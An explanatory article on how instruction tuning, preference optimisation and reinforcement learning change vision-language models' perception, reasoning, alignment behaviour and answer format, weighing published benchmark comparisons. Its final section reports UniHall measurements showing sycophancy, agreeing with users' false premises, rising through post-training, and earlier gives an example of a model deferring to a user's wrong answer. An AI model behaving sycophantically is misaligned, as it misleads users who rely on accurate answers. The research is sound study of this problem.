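# What instruction tuning changes in vision-language models: perception, reasoning, alignment behaviour or answer format

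## Vision-language models, their training stages and the question

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents, answer questions about charts and operate software from screenshots. Developers first pre-train them on large collections of images and text, then apply instruction tuning, which is supervised training on examples of an instruction and a good response. Scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers) usually rise with instruction tuning. The model may be perceiving images better, reasoning better or behaving differently towards the user, or it may only be giving answers in a form that the benchmark's marking program recognises. The cause matters to developers because a model that misreads images needs different training data from one that writes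 a sentence where the test requires a letter.

### From image to answer

Suppose a user uploads a bar chart showing that a company sold 40 units in 2021, 55 in 2022 and 70 in 2023. The user asks by how many units sales rose from 2021 to 2023, gives the options A (15), B (20), C (30) and D (40), and requests only the letter. The right answer is C.

The image first enters a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into a set of numerical vectors. LLaVA, an early and widely copied vision-language model, took its encoder from CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with captions (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The encoder cuts the chart into a grid of patches and produces one vector for each. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that in LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, this gives 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

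The language model cannot use these vectors as they stand, because its own word vectors have a different length and encode different things. A small network, the connector, does the conversion. In the original LLaVA it was a single matrix multiplication,

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's vectors, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights and $H_v$ holds the result. In the LLaVA-1.5 example, 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers become 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers, the same length as a word vector.

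These converted vectors sit in the language model's input next to the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), describing Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL models, compares them to "the embedding of any other token", a token being a word or piece of a word. The language model writes its answer one token at a time, using the image vectors, the question and what it has written so far. Before the first step, it assigns a probability to every token it could begin with, including the letter "C" and words such as "Sales" that could start a sentence. A model may therefore rate C above the other three letters and still not begin with a letter.

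Newer models keep this outline but change the parts. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector in Qwen3-VL models merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one. Additional connectors, meant to preserve visual detail, feed vectors from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. In every version, the language model receives the height of the third bar only as information encoded in some of these vectors, so the model can lose it in the encoder, in the connector or in the language model's use of the vectors.

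### The training stages

During pre-training the model learns to predict the next token in very large amounts of data. When the data includes images, developers must choose what the model should predict. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3*, compute the loss, the quantity that training reduces, on text tokens only, and use the image as context. This objective rewards an accurate internal representation of the chart only indirectly, where visual information helps to predict the accompanying text.

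Instruction tuning differs from pre-training mostly in its data, since the next-token objective hardly changes. Each example contains an instruction, usually an image, and a target response, and training raises the probability of the response. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers may update the connector alone, small added modules, the language model, the encoder, or everything. Developers also differ on where pre-training ends and instruction tuning begins.

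The data also teach several things at once. Liu and colleagues built LLaVA's 158,000 examples by giving text-only GPT-4 the captions and object coordinates of photographs and asking it to write dialogue about them. It produced 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers that required reasoning. One such answer can teach LLaVA to find a suitcase in the picture, infer that the luggage may not fit in the car, and reply like a helpful assistant.

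Preference optimisation usually follows. The training data now contain two responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. InternVL3 uses a standard loss for this. It starts from how far training has shifted the log-probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ a fixed copy of the model from which training began. The loss then compares the shift for the chosen response, $y_c$, with the shift for the rejected one, $y_r$:

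$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta \, [r(y_c) - r(y_r)])$$ The function $\sigma$ squeezes its input to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how heavily departures from the fixed copy count. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the chosen response, relative to that copy, by more than it raises the probability of the rejected one. Zhu and colleagues add a term for the absolute quality of each response and the ordinary next-token loss.

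In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces its own attempts, and a program rewards those whose final answer it can confirm. For the chart question, the program rewards any attempt that ends in C, however the model reached that answer. The reward can therefore strengthen careful reading of the bars, correct subtraction or the habit of finishing with a letter, and often all three together.

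This order is common but not fixed. The Qwen team adds a stage between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning in which smaller models learn from a stronger one. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), a study of text models, applied reinforcement learning to models without instruction tuning and reached nearly the same score on one instruction-following test as it did with tuned models. *MMRPT* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moved reinforcement learning into pre-training.

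### Two recipes and what comes before tuning

LLaVA started from Vicuna, a finished language model that Liu and colleagues chose because it followed text instructions best among the public models of the time. In the first stage, they trained only the connector, for one pass over 595,000 image-caption pairs, each rewritten as a request for a brief description. In the second stage, they trained the connector and the language model together on the 158,000 image instructions. The encoder stayed frozen throughout.

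LLaVA's checkpoint (the saved state of a model) from just before image instruction tuning had already been instruction-tuned on text. Its training up to then had paired images only with requests to describe them briefly, never with a question about a chart. The name of this first stage is unsettled, since Liu and colleagues call it pre-training but also count it as half of a "two-stage instruction-tuning procedure".

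Native multimodal pre-training instead trains the whole model on multimodal data and text together before instruction tuning. Zhu and colleagues trained all parts of InternVL3 on about 200 billion tokens, three quarters from multimodal data and the rest from plain text. The multimodal data already included question answering, charts, mathematics, scanned text and multi-turn dialogue. They started from pre-trained language models and deliberately avoided instruction-tuned variants. They then trained InternVL3 on 21.7 million instruction examples and about 300,000 preference examples. The checkpoint before instruction tuning had therefore already been trained on a great many charts and questions about them, although its language model had not gone through a separate instruction-tuning stage.

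The word "native" also has a stricter sense. *More Than Seeing* (2026) reserves it for a single model trained from scratch on interleaved images and text, whereas Zhu and colleagues began with existing encoders and language models to save computation. Both senses involve mixing images and text early. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports better results from including a small share of images early in pre-training than from adding them late.

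Many current models fall in between. Qwen3-VL starts with a connector warm-up like LLaVA's, but on 67 billion tokens. Training then updates every part of the model on roughly 2 trillion more tokens, before a last phase for very long inputs. Its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, used about 4 trillion tokens over three phases, according to the figures in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3-VL's pre-training data include visual question answering, more than 60 million school and university exercises and more than 12 million worked solutions with images. The instruction-tuning set has about 1.2 million examples of all kinds, roughly a tenth of the number of worked solutions in pre-training. These proportions fit the Qwen team's description of instruction tuning as a stage that "activates latent reasoning skills".

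A gain from instruction tuning therefore reflects different things in different models. In LLaVA, instruction tuning includes the first real training in answering questions about images. In Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, most of that training happens before instruction tuning, so a result from one recipe may not carry over to the other.

### What "base" refers to

Labels such as "base" and "untuned" often don't make clear which checkpoint a study started from. *LoopVL* (2026) uses "Base" strictly, for the model after image-text training and before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025), the "base model" of a vision-language model is the text-only language model underneath it. *A Progressive Training Strategy for Embodied Vision-Language Models to Mitigate Spatio-Temporal Hallucinations* (2026) reports the "untuned" performance of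 Qwen2.5-VL-7B, meaning its performance before the paper's own fine-tuning. Many reinforcement-learning papers use "base" for a model that its developers had already instruction-tuned.

A *pre-trained checkpoint* is the model as saved before any instruction tuning. A *starting checkpoint* is the model a given experiment begins with, whether or not it has been tuned. *Read Before You Use* (2026) names Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct as its starting checkpoints. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate results for the same model after instruction tuning and after reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning improves an already tuned model by five points, that gain is evidence about reinforcement learning, not about what instruction tuning did earlier.

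Sometimes there is no earlier score. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* gives no scores for its pre-trained models before reinforcement learning, citing their lack of a chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

### One question, four ways to fail

The chart question can go wrong in four ways.

*Perception* means extracting from the image the facts that the question needs. A model that misreads the 2023 bar as 60 and then correctly subtracts 40 makes a perception error and answers B. *Reasoning* means deriving the answer from those facts. A model that writes down all three sales figures correctly but subtracts the 2022 figure, instead of the 2021 figure, from the 2023 figure makes a reasoning error and answers A.

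*Alignment behaviour* covers how a model responds to the user and handles uncertainty: whether it follows instructions, refuses when it should, indicates when it cannot determine the answer, and resists false premises. Suppose the user adds that a colleague is sure the answer is D. If the model works out 30 but still answers D, its perception and reasoning were good enough, and the error comes from deferring to the user. Confidently giving a figure when a stain covers the third bar would also be a failure of alignment behaviour.

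*Answer format* is the form in which the benchmark expects the reply. A model that writes "Sales went up by thirty units" has the right answer, but a marking program that searches for a single letter gives it no credit. One could also call this a failure to follow instructions, so the distinction between answer format and alignment behaviour is partly a matter of convention. The distinction is still useful because a more tolerant marking program would raise the score without any change to the model.

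A benchmark scores all of these as zero. The wrong letter doesn't reveal the cause, since a model may answer B because it misread a bar or because the user suggested B. A correct letter can also be luck, since a model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time.

### Three accounts of what tuning does

The *reasoning and alignment account* holds that pre-training supplies the abilities and that tuning refines how the model reasons and behaves. The survey of post-training takes roughly this view, describing a progression from "capability activation to policy refinement". When the Qwen team fine-tuned the language model inside Qwen3-VL on text from a stronger teacher, with no images, reasoning improved on tasks with images as well. This gives the account some support, since better perception is unlikely to explain the improvement. However, this fine-tuning came after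 instruction tuning, and the teacher's text could also have taught the model a more convenient answer format.

According to the *perception account*, pre-training leaves the model poor at perceiving the image, and instruction tuning makes up for it. Zheng and colleagues argue that captions teach models to favour surface cues in language over what the picture shows. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that language dominates the training signal and visual features adapt too little. Both arguments are about how joint training goes wrong, and neither includes a measurement of what instruction tuning repairs. LLaVA's encoder never changes, so any gain in perception has to come from the connector and the language model making better use of the same vectors. A less flattering version of the account is that tuning teaches the model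 to guess well from the wording when it perceives the image poorly.

According to the *format account*, tuning mainly teaches the model to answer in the format the test requires. This account is appealing partly because a score can change when researchers change only how they read the answer. The accounts can be told apart because they lead to different predictions.

| Check | Reasoning and alignment | Perception | Format |
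|---|---|---|---|
| Write the chart's figures into the question as text | Gain from tuning remains | Gain shrinks | Gain remains while the marker insists on a letter |
| Remove the image | Little gain remains on questions that need it | Little gain remains, unless tuning taught better guessing | Some gain remains, because the tuned model at least guesses a letter |
| Accept the right answer in any wording | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain mostly disappears |
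| Teach both models the format first | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain mostly disappears |
| See where gains are largest | Questions with several steps; false premises | Questions about fine visual detail | Tests with strict answer forms |

More than one account can be true at once, and how much each explains depends on the training recipe. The perception account seems most plausible for LLaVA, because its warm-up is brief. The format account looks more plausible for Qwen3-VL, which has been trained on most of the tasks before instruction tuning begins.

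### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The format account comes from work on text models. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pre-training, while "alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. They tested this by tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its responses as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Judges also tended to prefer it to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* obtained strong assistant behaviour from untuned text models by putting well-chosen examples in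 the prompt.

LIMA was evaluated mainly by which responses people preferred, and style affects those preferences. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) scored models on task benchmarks with objective answers. They found that performance kept rising with the number of tuning examples, following a power law, and called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counted as superficial only what a model gains from adjusting its final output layer. This adjustment reproduced the safety gains of alignment but left a gap on grade-school mathematics and a truthfulness test.

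Part of the dispute was about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the word with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with the help of a given model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

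$T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's weights and $P_\theta$ a program with access to them. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a set of weight changes, and everything in it counts toward its length. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pre-trained model is available. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the measured lengths are upper bounds.

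The measurements favour this restated hypothesis. Pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on grade-school mathematics problems, but a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2%. The hypothesis is also consistent with the finding of Raghavendra and colleagues, because a short program can be enough to do a task fairly well even if doing it very well requires a long one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training only the output layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, so the output-layer test is a poor gauge of how much a model has to learn.

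They also compared training stages. Pre-training raised the best mathematics score they could reach with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 from 1.1% to 67.6%, but reaching 67.6% took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly raised the score further. Post-training also raised the best score of another model, SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Some of the effect of post-training may come from practice, since both models' post-training data included training material for this benchmark.

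The restated hypothesis supports the format account less than its origins suggest. A few hundred bytes can prompt a model to answer with a letter, but they can also prompt it to work through a problem step by step, which changes its reasoning before it answers. The evidence also comes entirely from text models, which were pre-trained on enormous amounts of language. LLaVA's language model had no comparable training on images, and so no comparable visual ability for instruction tuning to bring out.

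## Benchmark scores before and after instruction tuning

The simplest way to measure what instruction tuning adds is to run the same benchmarks on a model before and after tuning. The InternVL team has published several such comparisons. Other researchers have compared checkpoints on text-only tests, which do not require perception.

### InternVL before instruction tuning

To test how well a model can perform with pre-training alone, Zhu and colleagues changed how InternVL2-8B, an earlier model in the family, was trained. That model is usually trained much like LLaVA, with a connector warm-up followed by instruction tuning. They replaced the warm-up with native multimodal pre-training and kept the architecture, initial weights and training data the same. Before any instruction tuning, the new model roughly matched the fully trained InternVL2-8B on most benchmarks. Instruction tuning then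 raised its scores further.

The matching scores are evidence against strong versions of two accounts: that pre-trained models perceive images poorly until instruction tuning fixes the problem, and that high scores depend on a habit of answering in the right format that only instruction tuning can teach. If either were true, this pre-trained model should have scored much lower. But InternVL's pre-training data include question answering and dialogue, so the model may have learned both to perceive images well and to answer in the right format during pre-training.

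The further gain is harder to interpret because Zhu and colleagues used higher-quality data to achieve it. It could come from instruction tuning as a stage or simply from the better data. Tuning the ordinary InternVL2-8B on the same data would have helped to separate the two.

Scores for the newer InternVL3-8B give an idea of how large the changes are, although they come from two separate experiments. Zhu and colleagues scored the pre-trained checkpoint while comparing position encodings, which mark each input's place in the sequence. They scored the finished model, after instruction tuning and preference optimisation, to rank it against competing models.

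| Benchmark | Pre-trained | Finished | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 78.7 | 80.2 | +1.5 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 81.7 | 85.2 | +3.5 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 82.2 | 86.6 | +4.4 |
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 52.4 | 62.7 | +10.3 |

The pre-trained column uses the position setting that matches the finished model. AI2D has two versions, and the table shows the lower of the finished model's two scores. Scores also rose on two document tests, from 90.2 to 92.7 on DocVQA and from 71.4 to 76.8 on InfoVQA, but the pre-trained and finished models were tested on different sets of questions.

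Most of the finished model's ability on the first three tests was in place before instruction tuning. The pre-trained InternVL3-8B was already about level with the finished InternVL2-8B, which scores 77.4 on TextVQA and 83.3 on ChartQA, though the two have different language models. The gain on TextVQA is small compared with the effect of changing the position setting, which moved the pre-trained score between 78.0 and 79.0.

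MMMU is the exception, and nearly all of its gain came from instruction tuning, since the score was already 61.9 before preference optimisation. MMMU questions require subject knowledge and often several steps of working, whereas much of the difficulty in TextVQA is reading the words in the picture. The reasoning account predicts this pattern, but the pattern is only weak evidence for it. Most MMMU questions are multiple choice, so better handling of the answer format could contribute to the gain, and the two checkpoints may have had different prompts. A tuned model that works through a problem before choosing a letter also has an advantage over a pre-trained one that chooses immediately.

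The effect of preference optimisation is easier to isolate. Zhu and colleagues took the preference-optimisation questions from the instruction-tuning set, so only the responses were new to the models. Average scores on seven reasoning and mathematics benchmarks rose at every model size, by 0.5 points for the 1-billion-parameter model, 2.9 for the 8-billion one and 4.1 for the 78-billion one. They credit the training method rather than the data for the gains. However, the responses came from the 8-, 38- and 78-billion-parameter models, so the smaller models were also learning from stronger ones.

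### InternVL3.5, stage by stage

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, published scores after three successive stages of post-training. The first is instruction tuning, on a mixture that includes long worked solutions from a large reasoning model. Wang and colleagues kept solutions with correct answers, clear reasoning and consistent formatting. The second is preference optimisation, which they call offline reinforcement learning because the responses already exist when training starts. In the third, online reinforcement learning, the model generates a group of responses to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average:

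$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. Training makes a response with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If every response in the group receives the same reward, the question provides no training signal.

These are the averages over seven benchmarks at each stage:

| Model | Instruction-tuned | + preference optimisation | + online reinforcement learning |
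|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25.7 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| 2B | 38.5 | 41.1 | 50.7 |
| 4B | 49.4 | 52.3 | 57.4 |
| 8B | 53.6 | 56.3 | 60.3 |
| 14B | 54.9 | 56.6 | 62.0 |
| 30B | 52.7 | 56.1 | 59.0 |
| 38B | 57.7 | 61.4 | 66.0 |
| 241B | 60.4 | 62.4 | 66.9 |

The two later stages together added 6.3 to 12.2 points, and online reinforcement learning contributed the larger part at every size except 30B. None of this gain came from instruction tuning, and the comparison does not include scores for the pre-trained models.

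The averages also cannot show a change in perception, because all seven benchmarks test reasoning or mathematics. MathVerse comes closest to testing perception, since Wang and colleagues used its vision-only version, which puts the whole problem into the picture. The 8B model's score on it rose from 55.8 to 61.5. Better reading of diagrams or better geometry could explain part of that rise. Wang and colleagues also credit reinforcement learning with gains on text-only reasoning tests, so at least some of the improvement is probably unrelated to perception. Their results on hallucination, which are evidence about alignment behaviour, follow a different pattern from these averages.

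The gains also varied between benchmarks, which the average does not show. For the 8B model, the two later stages added 11 points on WeMath, a mathematics test, but only 3.4 on LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning. The LogicVista score was higher after preference optimisation, then fell slightly. A general improvement in reasoning might be expected to raise scores more evenly, although the tests differ in difficulty and in how closely they resemble the training data.

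How much a stage adds depends on what came before it. Starting from the same instruction-tuned 8B model, Wang and colleagues reached 56.3 with only preference optimisation and 58.2 with only a long run of online reinforcement learning. Preference optimisation followed by a shorter online run reached 60.3 with about half the computation of the long run. So even a clean measurement of what one stage adds in one recipe would be a poor guide to what it adds in another.

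Changes between model generations can be larger still. The instruction-tuned InternVL3.5-8B scored 9.3 points higher than the finished InternVL3-8B, which had also gone through preference optimisation. The newer model used a different language model and new reasoning data, so the difference does not measure the effect of instruction tuning.

### Pre-trained scores with no counterpart

A published score for a pre-trained checkpoint is useful here only if the tuned model was scored on the same benchmark. In *Mono-InternVL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024) described a model that has no separate vision encoder and processes image patches inside the language model. They scored its pre-trained checkpoints mainly on captioning, but their main results for the tuned model cover sixteen other benchmarks, so the two sets of scores give no before-and-after difference.

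Captioning scores can change a lot within pre-training. Luo and colleagues trained their model first on noisy web captions, then on captions written by another model, and finally on a mix that added more varied captions, object detection and text recognition. During this last phase, the model's score on the captioning benchmark NoCaps rose from 54.1 to 116.5, but its score on Flickr30k, another captioning benchmark, rose only from 72.7 to 77.3. Both scores measure similarity to captions written by people. The new data included human captions from COCO, whose style NoCaps follows closely, so the model may have learned to write the expected kind of caption. It may also have perceived more, since Luo and colleagues let it use more image patches and trained more of its weights in that phase. If a change of style explains much of the NoCaps gain, pre-training can also raise scores by teaching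 an answer format.

Luo and colleagues also varied the pre-training while keeping the instruction tuning fixed. They trained two versions of the model on the same 61 million image-text pairs and then on the same instruction data. Pre-training updated all of the first version but only the new visual parts of the second, leaving its original language model frozen. The second version scored 18.8 points higher on science questions with images and 16.1 points higher on AI2D, but only 0.4 points higher on GQA, a test of questions about photographs. Luo and colleagues attribute the advantage to preserved language knowledge. This fits the uneven gains, because science questions depend more on knowledge than questions about photographs do. A model's score after instruction tuning can therefore depend heavily on how well pre-training preserved its language model.

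### Text-only models with and without examples

Text-only models remove the image altogether, so any change in score must come from something other than visual perception. One comparison even appears to show tuning doing harm. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested eight pairs of models, each made up of a pre-trained checkpoint and its instruction-tuned version. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the pre-trained checkpoint won in seven of the eight pairs when the prompt contained no examples. The largest gap was 32.67 points, for Llama3-70B. With eight worked examples in the prompt, each side won four times and the gaps were much smaller. Here are four of the pairs:

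| Model | No examples: pre-trained | No examples: tuned | Eight examples: pre-trained | Eight examples: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

The tuned models' scores without examples are doubtful measures of mathematical ability. Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, scored 17 points below Qwen3-0.6B, which is more than a thousand times smaller. With eight examples, Kimi-K2 scored 95.8. It is unlikely to have learned grade-school arithmetic from eight examples, so it probably had the ability already.

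The set-up is likely part of the reason. Munjal and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. They made the pre-trained models start each attempt with a different likely first token, which produces varied solutions. They sampled the tuned models' attempts at a temperature of 0.05, which is so low that most would be near-copies of one another. A model that solves a problem one time in five has about a 99% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, but only a 20% chance if all 20 are identical.

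The answer formats also differed. Tuned models had to return their reasoning and answer in JSON, while a small language model extracted the pre-trained models' answers from free text. Munjal and colleagues make no causal claim about instruction tuning and leave a test with identical sampling to future work. Their GSM8K result is stronger evidence that the evaluation method affects scores than that tuning damages reasoning.

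On MATH-500, a harder mathematics set, two programs marked the same answers. One scored the tuned Qwen3-14B 10.8 points below its pre-trained checkpoint, and the other scored it only 0.8 points below. But tuning raised the small Llama3-3B's score by more than 30 points under both programs, even though the sampling favoured the pre-trained checkpoint. Tuning may therefore help small models more, though better formatting could account for part of this gain too.

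Munjal and colleagues also report that pre-trained checkpoints scored higher in six of eight comparisons on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. Those results deserve less weight because the pre-trained versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, two unrelated models, have identical scores in six of the test's seven categories, which suggests an error in the table.

### Blocking the preferred word

*Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) tests how well each checkpoint performs when it cannot write what it normally would, using the same prompts, worked examples and scoring for both. Whenever the model is about to start a new word, a program blocks its most likely token, so the model uses the next most likely one and then finishes the word normally. For example, a solution that would have begun with "Sales" might begin with "The" instead. Stricter settings block the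 top two, four or eight tokens.

The main measure is retention, the share of problems solved under normal conditions that the model still solves with the block in place. With one token blocked, retention on GSM8K was as follows:

| Model | Pre-trained | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% |

In three of the four families the tuned model was far more robust. One might suspect that the block simply disturbs tuned models less. To check, Kamijo and colleagues measured how much less likely the model considered the forced token $x^*$ than its preferred token $x$:

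$$\Delta S = \log_2 P(x) - \log_2 P(x^*)$$

If the preferred token had a probability of 0.8 and the replacement 0.1, the disturbance would be 3 bits. In the three families where tuning helped, the disturbance was larger for tuned models than for untuned ones, but the tuned models kept more of their correct answers.

The Llama exception seems to depend on size. In the 70-billion-parameter version, a slightly different retention measure rose from 36% before tuning to 75% after, although this comes from a single run on 100 problems. In many of its failures, the tuned 8B model repeated the same calculation until it ran out of space or never stated a final answer, rather than making a simple arithmetic slip.

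This is better evidence for a change in reasoning than the GSM8K scores of Munjal and colleagues, because a fixed habit of formatting answers a certain way would not obviously help a model find another route through a problem. The benefit was small on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, so tuning did not make the models more robust at everything. However, recovering from a forced detour is only one part of reasoning, and getting better at it need not raise an ordinary benchmark score. The tuned checkpoints may also have gone through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, so the difference can only be attributed to post-training as a whole. Kamijo and colleagues ran only text-based tests.

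### What comparing checkpoints cannot settle

InternVL3.5, like InternVL3, receives some instruction-like training before instruction tuning. Its pre-training data include conversations, and Wang and colleagues compute the loss for these on the response alone, as is usual in instruction tuning. A score measured before instruction tuning would therefore already reflect part of what instruction tuning is supposed to add to such a model.

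Pre-training data can also include benchmark material. The last pre-training phase of Mono-InternVL included data from ChartQA, DocVQA and InfoVQA, all of which Luo and colleagues later used to test the tuned model. If a developer moved chart questions from the instruction-tuning set into pre-training, the finished model might be equally good at charts, but its pre-trained score would be higher and the apparent gain from tuning smaller. Outsiders can correct for this only if they know what data each stage contained. Many developers release a model's weights without its full training data, though the OLMo-2 developers publish both their data mixtures and training recipes.

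The choice of prompt also complicates the comparison. A tuned model is trained to use a chat template and can usually follow an instruction without examples, while a pre-trained checkpoint often needs worked examples. Using the same prompt for both can therefore put one at a disadvantage, but if the prompts differ, they may explain the difference in scores. One solution is to train both checkpoints on the same examples of the task before testing them.

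## Hallucination, sycophancy and refusal at each training stage

The benchmarks in these comparisons give little evidence about alignment behaviour, because most of their questions are answerable and contain no false premises. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, from August 2026, introduces UniHall, a benchmark that includes impossible questions and false premises. The paper reports results for InternVL3.5 at four sizes and after each of four training stages: pre-training, instruction tuning, preference optimisation, and the online reinforcement learning that produces the finished model. Unlike Wang and colleagues' stage-by-stage reasoning scores, these results include the checkpoint from before instruction tuning.

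### What UniHall counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent answer that the image or the known facts do not support. UniHall has 2,170 questions, each with an image, and sorts hallucinations into three groups. About 1,000 of the questions test for object errors, the group closest to perception errors. A model makes an object error when it names something that is not in the picture, gets an object's colour, number or size wrong, or invents a relation between objects.

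About 570 questions test for instruction errors. Some check whether the model distorts what the user told it. Others have no answer, such as a request for the last digit of pi, and the model should decline. A third group tests for sycophancy, which in UniHall means going along with a false premise. If a user asks whether the cancer in a scan is very serious, and the scan shows no cancer, "Yes, very serious" is a sycophantic answer. The remaining 600 questions test for knowledge errors, such as invented facts and citations.

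The main metric is the generic hallucination rate. Each question comes with acceptable answers and, usually, some plausible wrong ones. In effect, the scoring rule for a response $y$ is:

$$h(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ matches a listed wrong answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rate is the average of $h$ over all questions. A pattern-matching program checks yes/no answers, while a text-similarity measure and a GPT judge check open-ended ones. Only listed wrong answers count as hallucinations, so garbled responses, evasive responses and unlisted mistakes all count as free of hallucination. The average question has 0.84 listed wrong answers, so at least 16% of the questions have none.

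The rate agreed with human annotators on 74% of responses. The paper also gives three useful cross-checks. Two metrics split a response into separate claims and check each one, and a GPT judge gives a severity score, which agreed with the annotators more often (80%).

### Object errors and sycophancy in InternVL3.5

The table gives the generic hallucination rate, in percent, for object questions and for sycophancy questions.

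| Model | Questions | Pre-trained | Instruction-tuned | + preference optimisation | + reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Object | 36.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| 8B | Sycophancy | 18.5 | 26.5 | 28.0 | 36.5 |
| 14B | Object | 36.8 | 34.1 | 33.8 | 34.1 |
| 14B | Sycophancy | 24.5 | 30.5 | 31.0 | 39.0 |
| 30B | Object | 35.0 | 36.1 | 34.6 | 33.0 |
| 30B | Sycophancy | 12.5 | 22.0 | 24.0 | 22.0 |
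| 38B | Object | 36.3 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 32.7 |
| 38B | Sycophancy | 26.5 | 24.5 | 27.5 | 33.5 |

At the 8B model size, post-training reduced object errors by one percentage point, while sycophancy nearly doubled. Averaged over the four sizes, object errors fell from 36.1% to 33.8% and sycophancy rose from 20.5% to 32.8%. Instruction tuning accounts for 5.4 points of that rise, preference optimisation for 1.8 and reinforcement learning for 5.1.

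The 30B and 38B models depart from the pattern. At 30B, sycophancy rose by 9.5 points after instruction tuning but did not rise further after reinforcement learning. At 38B, it fell slightly after instruction tuning and rose later. That fall may not be real, because sycophancy rose on both claim-level metrics after instruction tuning at every size. At 38B, one metric went from 17.5% to 34.5% and the other from 13.5% to 18.8%.

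The sycophancy percentages all fit a set of 200 questions, which is small. For two independent samples of size $n$, the standard error of the difference between two rates is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For the 8B model's rise from 18.5% to 26.5%, this gives a standard error of about 4.2 points, so the 95% range for the 8-point rise is roughly 0 to 16. The full rise to 36.5% is about four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. The changes of 0.5 to 3 points after preference optimisation are too small to distinguish from zero. All the checkpoints answered the same questions, so the true uncertainty about each change is probably smaller than this formula implies. The shared questions also mean that the four model sizes are not independent tests, since a few oddly worded questions could affect them all.

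The evidence for better perception is weak. After instruction tuning, errors about relations between objects fell by 10 points at 14B and 8.5 at 38B, but by only 1 point at 8B, and they rose at 30B. There were only 200 relation questions, so even the largest of these changes is about two standard errors.

The yes/no questions bear on the format account. The pre-trained 8B checkpoint answered 21.6% of them wrongly, compared with 22.2% after instruction tuning and 24.9% after reinforcement learning. The pre-trained checkpoint had apparently already learned to answer such questions, as its pre-training data would suggest. This is somewhat uncertain because a reply containing neither "yes" nor "no" would not count as an error. But the pre-trained and instruction-tuned error rates were within about a percentage point of each other at all four model sizes. If the pre-trained checkpoints had often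 failed to answer, they would also have had to make enough extra mistakes on the other questions to offset the missing answers almost exactly at every size.

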